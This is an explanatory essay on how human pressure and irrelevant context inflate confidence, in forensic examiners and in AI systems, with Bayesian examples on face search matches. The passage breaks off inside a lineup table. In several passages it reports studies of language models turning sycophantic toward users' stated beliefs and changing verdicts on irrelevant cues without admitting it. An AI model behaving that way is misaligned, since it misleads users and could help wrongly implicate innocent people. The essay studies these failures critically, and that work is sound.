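# How human pressure inflates AI confidence, and what forensic bias research offers against it

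## Two ways human pressure produces false certainty

When an AI system judges whether a scan shows a tumour, a contract clause would hold up in court, or a face on camera belongs to someone in a police database, its confidence should depend on the evidence. But it can also depend on how someone phrases the question and on what the people involved in the case already believe. False certainty is confidence higher than the evidence supports. A correct answer can still be falsely certain, as when someone is sure a fair coin will land heads and it does.

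Forensic experts, who examine fingerprints, DNA, faces and other traces for investigators and courts, had this problem well before language models existed. Researchers have spent two decades measuring it and developing procedures to counter it. The best known is linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner records a judgement of the unknown item before seeing anything about the suspect.

### Operators and operator pressure

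Here, an operator is anyone who configures an AI system, puts a question to it or acts on its answer. Operators include the user at a keyboard, the company that deploys the system, the detective who reads its printout and the supervisor who wants the case closed. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith use the word for those who build products on the company's platform, as distinct from users. *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies it to providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Neither definition singles out the person who only reads a result and acts on it, although the problem often starts with that person.

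Operator pressure is anything an operator says, asks for or reveals that favours a particular answer, or a more certain one, without adding relevant evidence. For example, an operator who asks for a judgement about a face and adds "we're fairly sure it's him" is exerting pressure, because the remark contains no evidence about the face. Supplying a second, sharper photograph is not pressure, because it is evidence that ought to change the judgement.

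An operator can pressure an AI without intending to. A leading question ("which features show that this is the same man?") assumes the conclusion. A demand for a yes or a no rules out "the image is too poor to tell", which may be the only accurate answer. Even a passing mention of the prime suspect is enough to show which answer would be welcome. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a mathematical analysis of why language models agree with their users, defines a user's stance broadly enough to cover such cases. The user may state it outright, imply it through framing or tone, or build it up over several messages.

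### Three things called confidence

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a question with four lettered options, the probability it assigns to the letter B measures its internal confidence in B. Stated confidence is the certainty the finished text expresses, whether as a number ("80% sure"), a word ("probably") or a refusal to answer. Perceived confidence is how certain that text seems to a reader.

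Each can be more or less well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy more or less closely. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gives each answer 80% confidence. If 80 of the answers are right, the system is calibrated. If 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, though nobody could tell this from a single answer. Well-calibrated confidence isn't always useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

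The three kinds of confidence differ in calibration. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 openly available models of small to medium size on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, so that zero is perfect. When the models simply answered, their internal probabilities had a mean error of 0.11. When the models also had to express their confidence in words, the error of those internal probabilities rose to 0.28. Percentages stated by the models were the worst calibrated signal, and they clustered on multiples of five. When the models had to write free answers instead of choosing a letter, their internal probabilities were no longer the best calibrated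 signal, with an error of 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 for hedging words.

Readers can add further error when they judge how confident an answer is. Terranova and colleagues asked ten English speakers to mark the lowest and highest confidence that each hedged answer seemed to convey, and the average range was about 23 percentage points wide. A word such as "probably" is therefore open to a wide range of interpretations, and other information about the case can influence which one a reader chooses. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared the models' own confidence with that of people who had read the models' explanations, and found the people much less well calibrated. Much of their error came from giving high confidence ratings to answers that were often wrong. Fluent prose may contribute. In *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*,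 the forensic researcher Osborne warns that text that is easy to read tends to feel credible and complete even when its reasoning is not.

To correct for all this, an operator would need to know how far to discount a given model's stated confidence, but developers rarely publish that figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration scores.

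### Pressure on the system and pressure on the reader

Operator pressure can raise confidence by changing the system's output. In language models this usually takes the form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to move towards what the user says or seems to want. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models from seven families agreed with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average after a simple remark such as "I believe the answer is X". The pressure may also begin before the conversation, for example with a company's standing instruction that its assistant should sound decisive.

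Pressure can also leave the output exactly as it was and change how a person reads it. Two well-studied biases work in this way.

Contextual bias is a change in a judgement caused by information that has no bearing on the task, which forensic researchers call task-irrelevant information. A suspect's confession may matter a great deal to a jury, but it cannot help an examiner decide whether two fingerprints have the same source, because the ridges look the same whether or not anyone confessed. Relevance thus depends on the question the examiner has to answer. However, Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, found no consensus among analysts about which information their work required.

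Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. The standard definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, covers errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate. Hefetz (2025), in *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, borrows a scheme that distinguishes offloading routine work to a machine, interpreting jointly with it, and deferring to it. Automation bias is the particular hazard of deference, though a person can slide into deferring while believing the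 work is joint.

### What a fingerprint or face search returns

Both biases occur together in the database search. An investigator submits an image of unknown origin, called the probe. In a modern face search, software locates and aligns the face and converts it into a list of numbers, 512 of them in the systems tested in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025). The software then compares this list with the one stored for each image in the database, called the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score, the algorithm's measure of how alike the two images are. The software ranks the gallery by score and returns the top of the ranking as a candidate list. A fingerprint search also returns stored prints in order of similarity, and a human examiner decides which of them, if any, matches.

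A search produces a top-ranked candidate even when the true source is not in the gallery. That candidate is then an innocent person who resembles the probe, and a large gallery makes close resemblances easier to find. The similarity score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. Bhatta and colleagues call the score alone an unreliable guide to whether the right person is in the gallery.

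One remedy is a score threshold below which the system reports no match. The US standards institute NIST (2019) distinguishes investigation, where the threshold is zero and people judge whatever comes back, from identification, where a threshold applies. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also discards true ones. In at least 5% of the images NIST examined at that time, the search often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones. Algorithms have changed since 2019, but the trade-off remains. Bhatta and colleagues instead looked at where the top-ranked person's other stored photographs ranked. If the match is genuine, they should also rank high, while a chance resemblance in lighting or beard should not carry over to them. In one test with mugshot-quality search images, when a second photograph of the top-ranked person came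 second, the right person was in the gallery about 85% of the time. The right person was in the gallery for half the searches in that test, and that proportion may differ in police searches.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) points out that many face search systems also display biographical details, such as a criminal record, next to each candidate, along with the score, which is often presented as the system's confidence. The details can lead to contextual bias, and the score can lead to automation bias.

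For example, suppose a shop camera records a burglar's blurred face, and the detective already suspects a former employee named Cole. A face search returns ten candidates, with Cole third. The detective gives the still and Cole's photograph to an AI system and writes: "This is Cole, our suspect. Same man, yes or no?" A neutral question might have produced the answer that both faces have a broad jaw but the still is too blurred to decide, but this one produces "Yes, the features are consistent." The detective then shows the original candidate list to a colleague as a check, and mentions that Cole has a burglary conviction and no alibi. The colleague spends longer on the third picture and comes to see a resemblance.

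The case file now holds two confirmations that look independent, but the detective's suspicion shaped both. Preventing one error would not have prevented the other. A neutral question would have protected the AI system's answer, but not the colleague's judgment. If the conviction had been withheld from the colleague, the AI system's "yes" would still have been in the file.

### How far the comparison with forensic examiners holds

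Forensic examiners make the same kind of judgement repeatedly, so researchers can measure how consistent they are. In real cases the truth usually stays unknown, so confident mistakes often go uncorrected. Researchers can get round this by building test items whose source they know. Examiners also work among interested parties. Hefetz describes them as part of a network of institutional habits, information flows and social pressures that can shape their conclusions. Their errors can do serious harm. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites a US registry that links false or misleading forensic evidence to more than 1,000 wrongful convictions. Much high-stakes use of AI shares these conditions, including the lack of a known correct answer.

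Forensic examiners and language models are also both more easily biased when the evidence is ambiguous. Irrelevant case information sways examiners more on difficult fingerprints and distorted bite marks than on clear ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found a comparable pattern in twelve language models that gave yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, online comments and meals. A run of earlier "no" or "yes" verdicts in the same conversation shifted the next verdict by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model's answers already varied.

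The comparison also has limits. A model has no career to protect and does not tire over a shift. Unless someone adds a memory system, it remembers nothing between sessions, so an operator can give it the same item many times in fresh sessions, with and without a suggestive remark, and compare the answers. No laboratory can do this cleanly with a human examiner, who may remember the item.

Training can reward a language model for pleasing people. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers tune the language model towards answers with high predicted preference. If the raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, training can strengthen agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that the size of the shift depends partly on p × (1 − p), where p is the untuned model's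 chance of agreeing with the user's false belief. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so it limits the shift where the model was already nearly certain. Scoring practices also encourage false certainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research showing that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

An operator also cannot rely on a model to report the influence. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant cues, such as a text's origin or date, to tasks where language models chose between two answers. The models often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue.

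It is also becoming less safe to assume that an AI starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes personal assistants that write a user's claim into their notes and rely on it in a later chat, when they can no longer see the original conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the one a user's earlier misconception favoured. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it had the full earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had only short extracts supplied by Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. The extracts tended to keep the user's belief and omit the correction. In a further test on the moral questions, the rate with Mem0 was nearly the same whether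 the assistant had originally supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or objected to it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user had conceded the error in the first conversation.

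## How irrelevant case information changes expert judgement

In most experiments on contextual bias in forensic science, researchers keep an item the same, change the story that comes with it, and see whether the verdict changes. A changed verdict doesn't prove that the story was responsible, because people sometimes judge the same item differently the second time. *The forensic confirmation bias* (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013) cites research in which fingerprint examiners who saw the same evidence again reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. A convincing experiment therefore needs either a comparison group that judges the item without the story, or an effect too large for ordinary inconsistency to explain.

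### Fingerprint experts who contradicted themselves

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports the best-known experiment, which is also one of the smallest. It tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts agreed to be tested at some unannounced time within a year, so when the test came they took it for ordinary work. The researchers retrieved a pair of prints from case archives for each expert, which that same expert had judged a clear match in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing of the study and were given no background on the cases, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

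A colleague then gave each expert the old pair and falsely described it as the one that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing investigation, an error that led to the arrest of an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield. The description implied that the prints did not match. The experts had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One expert stood by the match. Of the four who changed their minds, only one became less certain, finding too little information to decide. The other three switched to a definite non-match.

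None of the experts re-examined an old pair without the story, so the experiment has no control group. Ordinary inconsistency is still unlikely to explain the changed verdicts. If each expert had a 10% chance of changing the verdict for no particular reason, at least four of the five would change it in about one of every 2,000 such experiments. With a 30% chance, which might be realistic for difficult prints, that would happen in about three of every 100.

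But five volunteers are too few to show how common the weakness is. Dror and colleagues reply that the result would still be serious if they had tested 50 experts and none of the other 45 had changed their verdicts, because a misleading story would have swayed four of the 50, or 8%. They also acknowledge that the story was unusually strong. Few examiners are ever told that the pair they are comparing is a famous mistake.

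Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, tested the kind of information that examiners meet in everyday cases, such as a suspect's confession or a verified alibi. Six experts each re-examined eight fingerprint pairs from their own past casework, believing the cases were new. They had originally called four of the pairs matches and four exclusions. Half of the pairs were ones the expert had originally rated as difficult. Each expert received case information with four pairs and none with the other four, a comparison that the Madrid experiment lacked.

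The experts changed six of their 48 earlier decisions. According to a presentation on the website of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, they changed four out of 24 (17%) with case information and two out of 24 (8%) without it. Later papers, including *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, correctly report that experts changed 17% of their judgements after learning of a confession or an alibi, but leave out the 8% they changed without case information.

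The experts changed two more decisions with case information than without it. If the six changes had been spread at random over the 48 decisions, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of at least four falling in the half with case information. One expert made three of the six changes. Taken alone, this experiment is therefore weak evidence that a confession or alibi changes fingerprint verdicts. It is better evidence that experts are inconsistent, since only two of the six experts repeated all their earlier decisions.

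### Disagreement that needs no story

Inconsistency is an even larger problem in the best-known DNA study. Analysts rarely disagree about a sample that contains one person's DNA in good condition. A mixture of several people's DNA is harder to interpret. The analyst reads a chart whose peaks mark genetic variants, and must decide which peaks are real rather than noise and which could have come from the suspect.

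*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) examines a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia. One of the attackers had accepted a plea bargain and testified against other men, who denied taking part. State law required corroborating evidence, so the prosecution depended on the DNA result. The original analysts worked in this context and concluded that one of the accused men could not be excluded as a contributor to the DNA mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same charts to 17 other analysts, along with the DNA profiles of the victim and three suspects and technical details such as the concentration of the sample, but did not tell them about the plea bargain. Twelve excluded the man, four called the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original conclusion.

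The study cannot isolate the effect of the case story because analysts were not randomly assigned to receive it. All 17 analysts worked without the story. Only the original analysts had it, and they may have differed from the 17 in training or habits. Dror and Hampikian therefore write only that the context may have influenced the original interpretation.

Their firmer finding is that the 17 analysts reached three different conclusions, even though they worked in the same laboratory, followed the same guidelines and read the same charts. Dror and Hampikian also cite work by NIST in which laboratories received identical mixture data and calculated how rare a matching profile would be. The answers ranged from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in 1.2 quadrillion. If analysts differ this much without being told about the case, a disagreement between two of them cannot by itself show that either was biased.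 With such a wide range, no single answer is obviously right, so irrelevant information can more easily influence the choice.

### Context that removes doubt

In both fingerprint experiments, the researchers recorded whether a verdict changed. In *The effect of contextual information on decision-making in forensic toxicology*, Hamnett and Dror (2020) also recorded how many people said they were unsure, which makes their study more informative about false certainty. They used a test that screens blood for opiates such as morphine. The test produces a colour, which an instrument converts to a number. In this study, samples below a cut-off of 0.63 were presumptively positive and needed a second, more precise test, while samples above it were negative.

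Fifty-eight university students of forensic science or forensic chemistry took part, and each was randomly assigned to see either the numbers alone or the numbers with a story about each death. One sample measured 0.67, just on the negative side, and its story strongly suggested that the dead person used heroin. The percentages below are for that sample.

| Answer | Without the story | With the story |
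|---|---|---|
| Correct (negative) | 70% | 59% |
| Wrong (positive) | 9% | 30% |
| Unsure | 21% | 11% |

"Unsure" was a reasonable answer, because some laboratories would treat a result this close to the cut-off as inconclusive. The story contained no information about the number or the cut-off, yet it roughly halved the share of students who expressed doubt and tripled the share who were wrong.

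These percentages represent few people. About three students gave the wrong answer without the story and eight with it. The students who saw stories also made more mistakes on the four clear-cut samples, with error rates of 15% to 19%, compared with 6% to 12.5% without stories. They did so even when the story suggested the correct answer, so being swayed by the story's suggested answer cannot be the whole explanation. The stories may have distracted the students, or the 26 students who received them may have been more careless with the numbers. Carelessness could also explain part of the borderline result.

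A second experiment, with 53 students from the same course, examined an earlier decision, which drugs to test for. It varied the dead person's age and ethnicity but kept the circumstances of each death the same. Students tended to order tests for medicines when the person was 66 or 74, and tests for drugs of abuse when the person was 18 or 21. *Contextual bias in forensic toxicology decisions* (2024) reports a follow-up in China with 159 working toxicologists, whose choice of tests for carbon monoxide and opiates also differed significantly with the case information. The effect on choosing tests therefore extends beyond students, but the evidence for an effect on reading a borderline number still comes only from the student experiment. Because there is no single correct choice of tests, these differences show that the information influenced the choice, not that it caused a mistake. The risk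 is that a laboratory misses a drug because it didn't test for it.

Irrelevant information can limit a search for digital evidence in the same way. In a study by Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror, 53 examiners from eight countries searched the same computer file for evidence of who had leaked confidential information. According to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*, most were from Norway, and they had four to five hours for the work. One group knew only the basic scenario. Each of the others also received information that strongly suggested guilt, weakly suggested guilt, or suggested innocence. The researchers counted how many of 11 preselected traces each examiner reported.

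No examiner found all 11 traces. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that the examiners who expected innocence found the fewest. Those given a weak suggestion of guilt, a wage dispute in which the suspect had sided with the workers, found significantly more. Those who believed the suspect had confessed found about as many as the group that knew only the scenario. So a stronger suggestion of guilt did not produce a stronger effect. Perhaps a confession makes a thorough search seem unnecessary, while a vague suspicion encourages the examiner to keep looking, but the study did not test this.

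Sunde and Dror also measured how far examiners with the same information agreed. On a scale where 0.80 is good and anything below 0.667 is inadequate, every group's agreement was inadequate. The two highest scores, 0.51 and 0.44, came from the group that had the confession and the group that had the suggestion of innocence. Examiners may agree more when they share a clear expectation, and such agreement would not be evidence that they are right. Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, make a similar suggestion about the Georgia DNA case, in which the analysts who knew the story gave a consistent answer and the 17 who did not were divided.

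### Why difficult items are the most vulnerable

In several experiments, context had more influence when the evidence was ambiguous. In early laboratory work by Dror's group, students who saw fingerprints in an emotional context declared more matches, but only when the prints were ambiguous. In the experiment with confessions and alibis, five of the six changed decisions involved pairs that the experts had rated as difficult. The toxicology students' judgements shifted most on the sample nearest the cut-off. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites a similar result for polygraph examiners, who were more influenced by outside information when the charts were inconclusive.

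*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a statistical analysis of forensic comparison, treats an examiner's task as a signal detection problem. Two prints from the same finger usually look more alike than two prints from different fingers, but the ranges of similarity overlap, because a distorted print can look unlike its true source and a stranger's print can look similar by chance. The examiner must therefore settle on a threshold of similarity for declaring a match. If news of a confession leads the examiner to lower that threshold slightly, the verdict changes from non-match to match only for pairs that fall between the old threshold and the new one.

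Context may change how similar two items appear, as well as how much similarity the examiner demands. In an experiment described in the same face search study, people rated photographs of an adult and a child as more alike when they believed the two were related, and this belief influenced the ratings more than whether they really were related. Kassin and colleagues describe classic work in which people watched blurred photographs come slowly into focus. The blurrier the picture at the start, the worse people were at recognising it later, apparently because they held on to their first guesses. Ambiguity matters here too, since a blurred image fits more guesses than a sharp one.

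Irrelevant information sometimes changes judgements of clear items too. One fingerprint expert in the confession and alibi experiment changed an easy match to an exclusion after receiving information that suggested exclusion. In the toxicology study, one clearly negative sample came with a story implying that someone had given morphine to a baby, and errors on it rose from 6% (two students) to 19% (five students). But these are only a handful of decisions, and several kinds of evidence, from both students and experts, support the overall pattern.

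Examiners are most likely to want a hint when the evidence is poor, which is also when irrelevant information affects their judgement most. Dror and colleagues note that prints from crime scenes are often distorted, incomplete or contaminated, so examiners regularly face difficult items.

### The bias blind spot

Many examiners accept that bias exists but do not believe it affects them, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In a survey by Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror, summarised by Curley and colleagues, forensic experts were most willing to recognise contextual bias in other forensic fields, less willing in their own field, and least willing to accept that it might influence their own judgements.

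The Madrid experiment counts against the view that bias is a failure of character, which a competent professional avoids by paying attention to the evidence. Kassin and colleagues quote a forceful defence of this view from 2007 by the chair of the Fingerprint Society, a professional association, who wrote that an examiner swayed by "stories and gory images" was either incapable of the job or so immature that he or she "should seek employment at Disneyland". All five experts in the experiment had long experience and were explicitly told to disregard the background, yet four changed their verdicts. The instruction was clearly not enough, but the experiment cannot show whether it helped a little, because every expert received it.

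Examiners also have little opportunity to discover their own bias. Someone who knows about a confession and then sees a match cannot compare it with what he or she would have seen without the confession. The fingerprint experts could have noticed the difference only if someone had shown them their old verdicts. Dror and colleagues see the one expert who kept to the original judgement as proof that greater objectivity is possible. They may be right, but one consistent verdict could also be luck, and nobody has found a way to tell in advance which examiners will resist misleading case information.

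### Objections and null results

Curley and colleagues offer the most detailed criticism of this research among the works discussed here. They point to small samples, the missing control group in the Madrid experiment, and statistical tests run on too few observations. They also note that many participants were students working without an examiner's usual tools and reporting scales. Participants differed in how much they knew about the purpose of the study, and people who guess the purpose may give the answer they think the researchers want. Several of the central experiments also come from a small group of researchers. Dror is an author of both fingerprint studies, the DNA study, the student toxicology study and the digital study, so independent replication matters more than the number of papers suggests.

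These objections apply more to some studies than to others. The Madrid experiment had a tiny sample and no control group, but its participants were practising experts who did not know they were in an experiment, so a wish to please the researchers cannot explain the result. The toxicology experiment used random assignment and a control group, but its participants were all students who knew they were taking part in research.

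Curley and colleagues describe work by Kerstholt and others in which irrelevant information did not affect comparisons of shoe prints or judgements about whether a particular gun had fired a bullet. A second bullet study used real cases and compared the first examiner with a second, who should have known less about the case. The researchers expected the first examiner to be more biased, but the second was more likely to conclude that the gun had fired the bullet. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim found that context influenced novices more than fingerprint experts, and that the novices made 46 errors while the experts made four. These results show that not every irrelevant detail sways every examiner, but they do not show that experts are immune, because small studies can miss a moderate effect.

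In an experiment by Searston, Tangen and Eva, people comparing fingerprints declared more matches when the crime was serious, but their overall accuracy stayed the same. Curley and colleagues take this as a sign that context does not necessarily cause error. However, overall accuracy combines two kinds of mistake. People who declare matches more readily make more false matches and miss fewer true ones. These changes can cancel out in the total, but a person whom a false match implicates in a serious crime is still harmed. In a second experiment, accuracy did fall after Searston and colleagues taught participants a misleading association between a type of case and the right answer. Curley and colleagues also argue that context sometimes makes verdicts more accurate, since police often suspect the right person, but whether this helps depends on how the rest of the legal process uses the verdict.

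### Which claims survive

The main reply to the critics is a systematic review by Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko, which covers 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Eleven of the studies gave practitioners or trainees information about the suspect or the crime, and nine of these found an effect. All four studies in which practitioners or trainees knew about an earlier examiner's decision also found an effect. Cooper and Meterko judged only two of the 29 studies too flawed to provide useful evidence, but they also made several of the criticisms that Curley and colleagues repeat, including that none of the studies explained how it had randomly assigned participants.

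Both reviewers worked for the Innocence Project, which campaigns to free wrongly convicted people. On its website, the organisation calls the results "very consistent" and concludes that even well-trained and well-intentioned examiners are not immune (Innocence Project, 2019). That conclusion is sound because it requires only that irrelevant information sways some examiners in some conditions, and the evidence for this comes from several disciplines and includes practitioners as well as students. However, a count of positive studies cannot show how large the effect is, and it may overstate the support for the theory if studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. A more recent paper, *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, still describes the whole field as "in its infancy".

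The evidence does not support a general figure for how often context changes a verdict. The 80% from the Madrid experiment comes from five people who were told an extreme story, and the 17% from the confession and alibi experiment differs by only two decisions from the result without case information. The Georgia study shows that analysts disagree about DNA mixtures, but it only suggests that the plea bargain biased anyone. The claim that context can make people more certain, rather than change their answer, has the least direct support, because few of these experiments recorded doubt separately.

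The effect on errors in real cases is also unknown, although exposure to irrelevant information is common. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that more than 40% of formal requests for forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record. To estimate how many wrong verdicts result, researchers would need to know three things that experiments so far have not measured: how often that information points to the wrong conclusion, how many items are ambiguous enough for it to matter, and how many of the resulting mistakes a second examiner catches.

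## How scores, base rates and repeated evidence mislead

People can become more confident than the evidence warrants by combining sound results wrongly, even when nobody lies and every examiner and algorithm performs as expected. They may overlook how unlikely a suspect was to be the culprit before the evidence was considered, or count one piece of evidence twice. Simple arithmetic shows how large these errors can be.

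### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for how far a new finding should change a belief. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare two rival hypotheses, for example that a suspect left a fingerprint and that someone else did. Odds of 1 to 4 correspond to a probability of 20%. The prior odds are the odds before a new finding, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is under the first hypothesis than under its rival. In an invented example, a certain degree of similarity appears in 80% of print pairs from the same finger and 2% of pairs from different fingers, so the likelihood ratio is 40. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 4 by 40 gives posterior odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%.

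The formula also gives an exact test of which information an examiner needs. According to *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a fact is relevant to the task if it changes the probability of the observed patterns under either hypothesis. For example, it is relevant that a print came from a curved surface, because curvature distorts prints. A confession is irrelevant to the examiner's task because it changes only the prior odds, which are for the court to assess, and not the likelihood ratio.

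Some examiners, particularly in Europe, report the likelihood ratio itself or a phrase based on it. A ratio of 100 often counts as "moderate support", and a ratio of a million or more as "extremely strong support". These phrases describe the strength of the evidence, but a reader can easily mistake them for the probability that the suspect is the source.

### A strong match that is probably wrong

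Suppose police search a database of 10 million faces for a culprit (all figures here are invented). There is a 50% chance that he is in the database and, if he is, a 90% chance that the search returns him. Each innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance of being returned by mistake. On average, the search will return 10 innocent people and 0.45 culprits (0.5 × 0.9), so about 4% of the people returned will be culprits (0.45 / 10.45).

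Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds for any one person in the database are 1 to 20 million. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by one in a million, which is 900,000, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 22. A ratio of 900,000 falls just short of "extremely strong support", yet about 96% of the people the search returns are innocent. "One in a million" is the chance that an innocent person gets onto the list, not the chance that a person on the list is innocent.

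Printing a score of 98 out of 100 beside every name would not change the 4%. Someone who scores far above the threshold may be more likely than the others to be the culprit, but the operator cannot tell how much more likely without knowing how often innocent people reach that score. The "93 percent match" in the case of Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested, was a score of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) warns that the confidence level a system attaches to a match may differ from the probability that the match is right. It describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software at its default confidence threshold of 80%. The software matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that police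 should set the threshold at 99%.

The invented false match rate is too high for good photographs. In tests summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, the best system compared each mugshot with 1.6 million others and produced a false match in about one search in 300. If false matches grow in proportion to the database, a search of 10 million would return an average of about 0.02 innocent people, and about 96% of the people returned would be the culprit.

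Blurred surveillance images can produce far more errors, and researchers lack large collections of such images with known identities to measure the rate. The rate also depends on who is in the picture. For one leading algorithm in 2025, it was about one in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65, though estimates for such narrow groups are noisy. The same score can therefore be strong evidence against one person and weak evidence against another.

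### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the findings are conditionally independent. This means that if we already knew whether the suspect was the source, knowing one finding would not help us predict the other. A confession and a fingerprint comparison can meet this condition if the examiner has not heard about the confession.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the prior odds that a suspect is guilty are 1 to 1,000. A fingerprint comparison has a likelihood ratio of 100, and an independent witness statement has a ratio of 10. Together they multiply the odds by 1,000, so the correct posterior odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

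Now suppose the examiner has read the witness statement and factors it into a reported ratio of 1,000. That figure is correct for the two pieces of evidence together, but the decision-maker thinks it describes the fingerprints alone and multiplies by 10 again for the witness. This counts the witness statement twice, so the odds become 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%, without any new evidence. Each person's reasoning would have been sound if the other had worked as expected.

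*What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) describes how this can happen in court. An examiner who cannot decide whether two prints match learns that the suspect has confessed, and reports a match. The jurors then count the confession twice, directly and through the fingerprint result, which they believe is independent.

The match is also weaker evidence than it would have been without the confession. Thompson supposes that an examiner working blind would wrongly match one in 10,000 pairs of prints from different people. If knowing about the confession raises that rate to one in 1,000, the match loses 90% of its value as evidence, other things being equal. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* reports a similar result from a statistical model fitted to a large study of fingerprint examiners.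 At the examiners' usual threshold, a declared match had a likelihood ratio of about 500. A small reduction in the threshold halved the ratio, and a larger one cut it to 39, because false matches increased much faster than true ones. The jurors therefore overrate the match both because it is weaker than usual and because part of its apparent strength comes from a confession they have already counted.

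For the same reason, the AI system's "yes" about Cole, the former employee in the earlier burglary example, cannot count as new evidence for the suspicion that helped produce it.

### When a lineup repeats the search

Evidence can also lose its independence without anyone passing on a hint. In an invented example, a witness picks the suspect out of a lineup. If 60% of witnesses would pick a guilty suspect and 10% would pick an ordinary innocent one, the likelihood ratio is 6. But if the police found the suspect by searching a large database for faces that resemble the culprit's, he would look like the culprit even if he were innocent, and perhaps 50% of witnesses would pick him. The ratio would then fall to 1.2.

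Such an identification adds almost no evidence, even if the witness is honest. If the suspect had a 4% chance of being the culprit after the database search, a pick with a ratio of 6 would raise it to about 21%, but one with a ratio of 1.2 would raise it only to about 5%. The same resemblance led to both the algorithm's match and the witness's pick, so the witness is unlikely to catch the algorithm's mistake.

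*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 104 university students. The students learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of similar-looking men. After a short break, they viewed six lineup photographs one at a time. Each lineup contained either the man himself or the closest lookalike that a face recognition algorithm had found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The other five photographs, the fillers, stayed the same.

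| Person in the suspect's place | Share of lineups in which students picked him | Likelihood ratio of a pick |
|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 54.9% | – |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 6.7 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 6.3 |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 2.7 |

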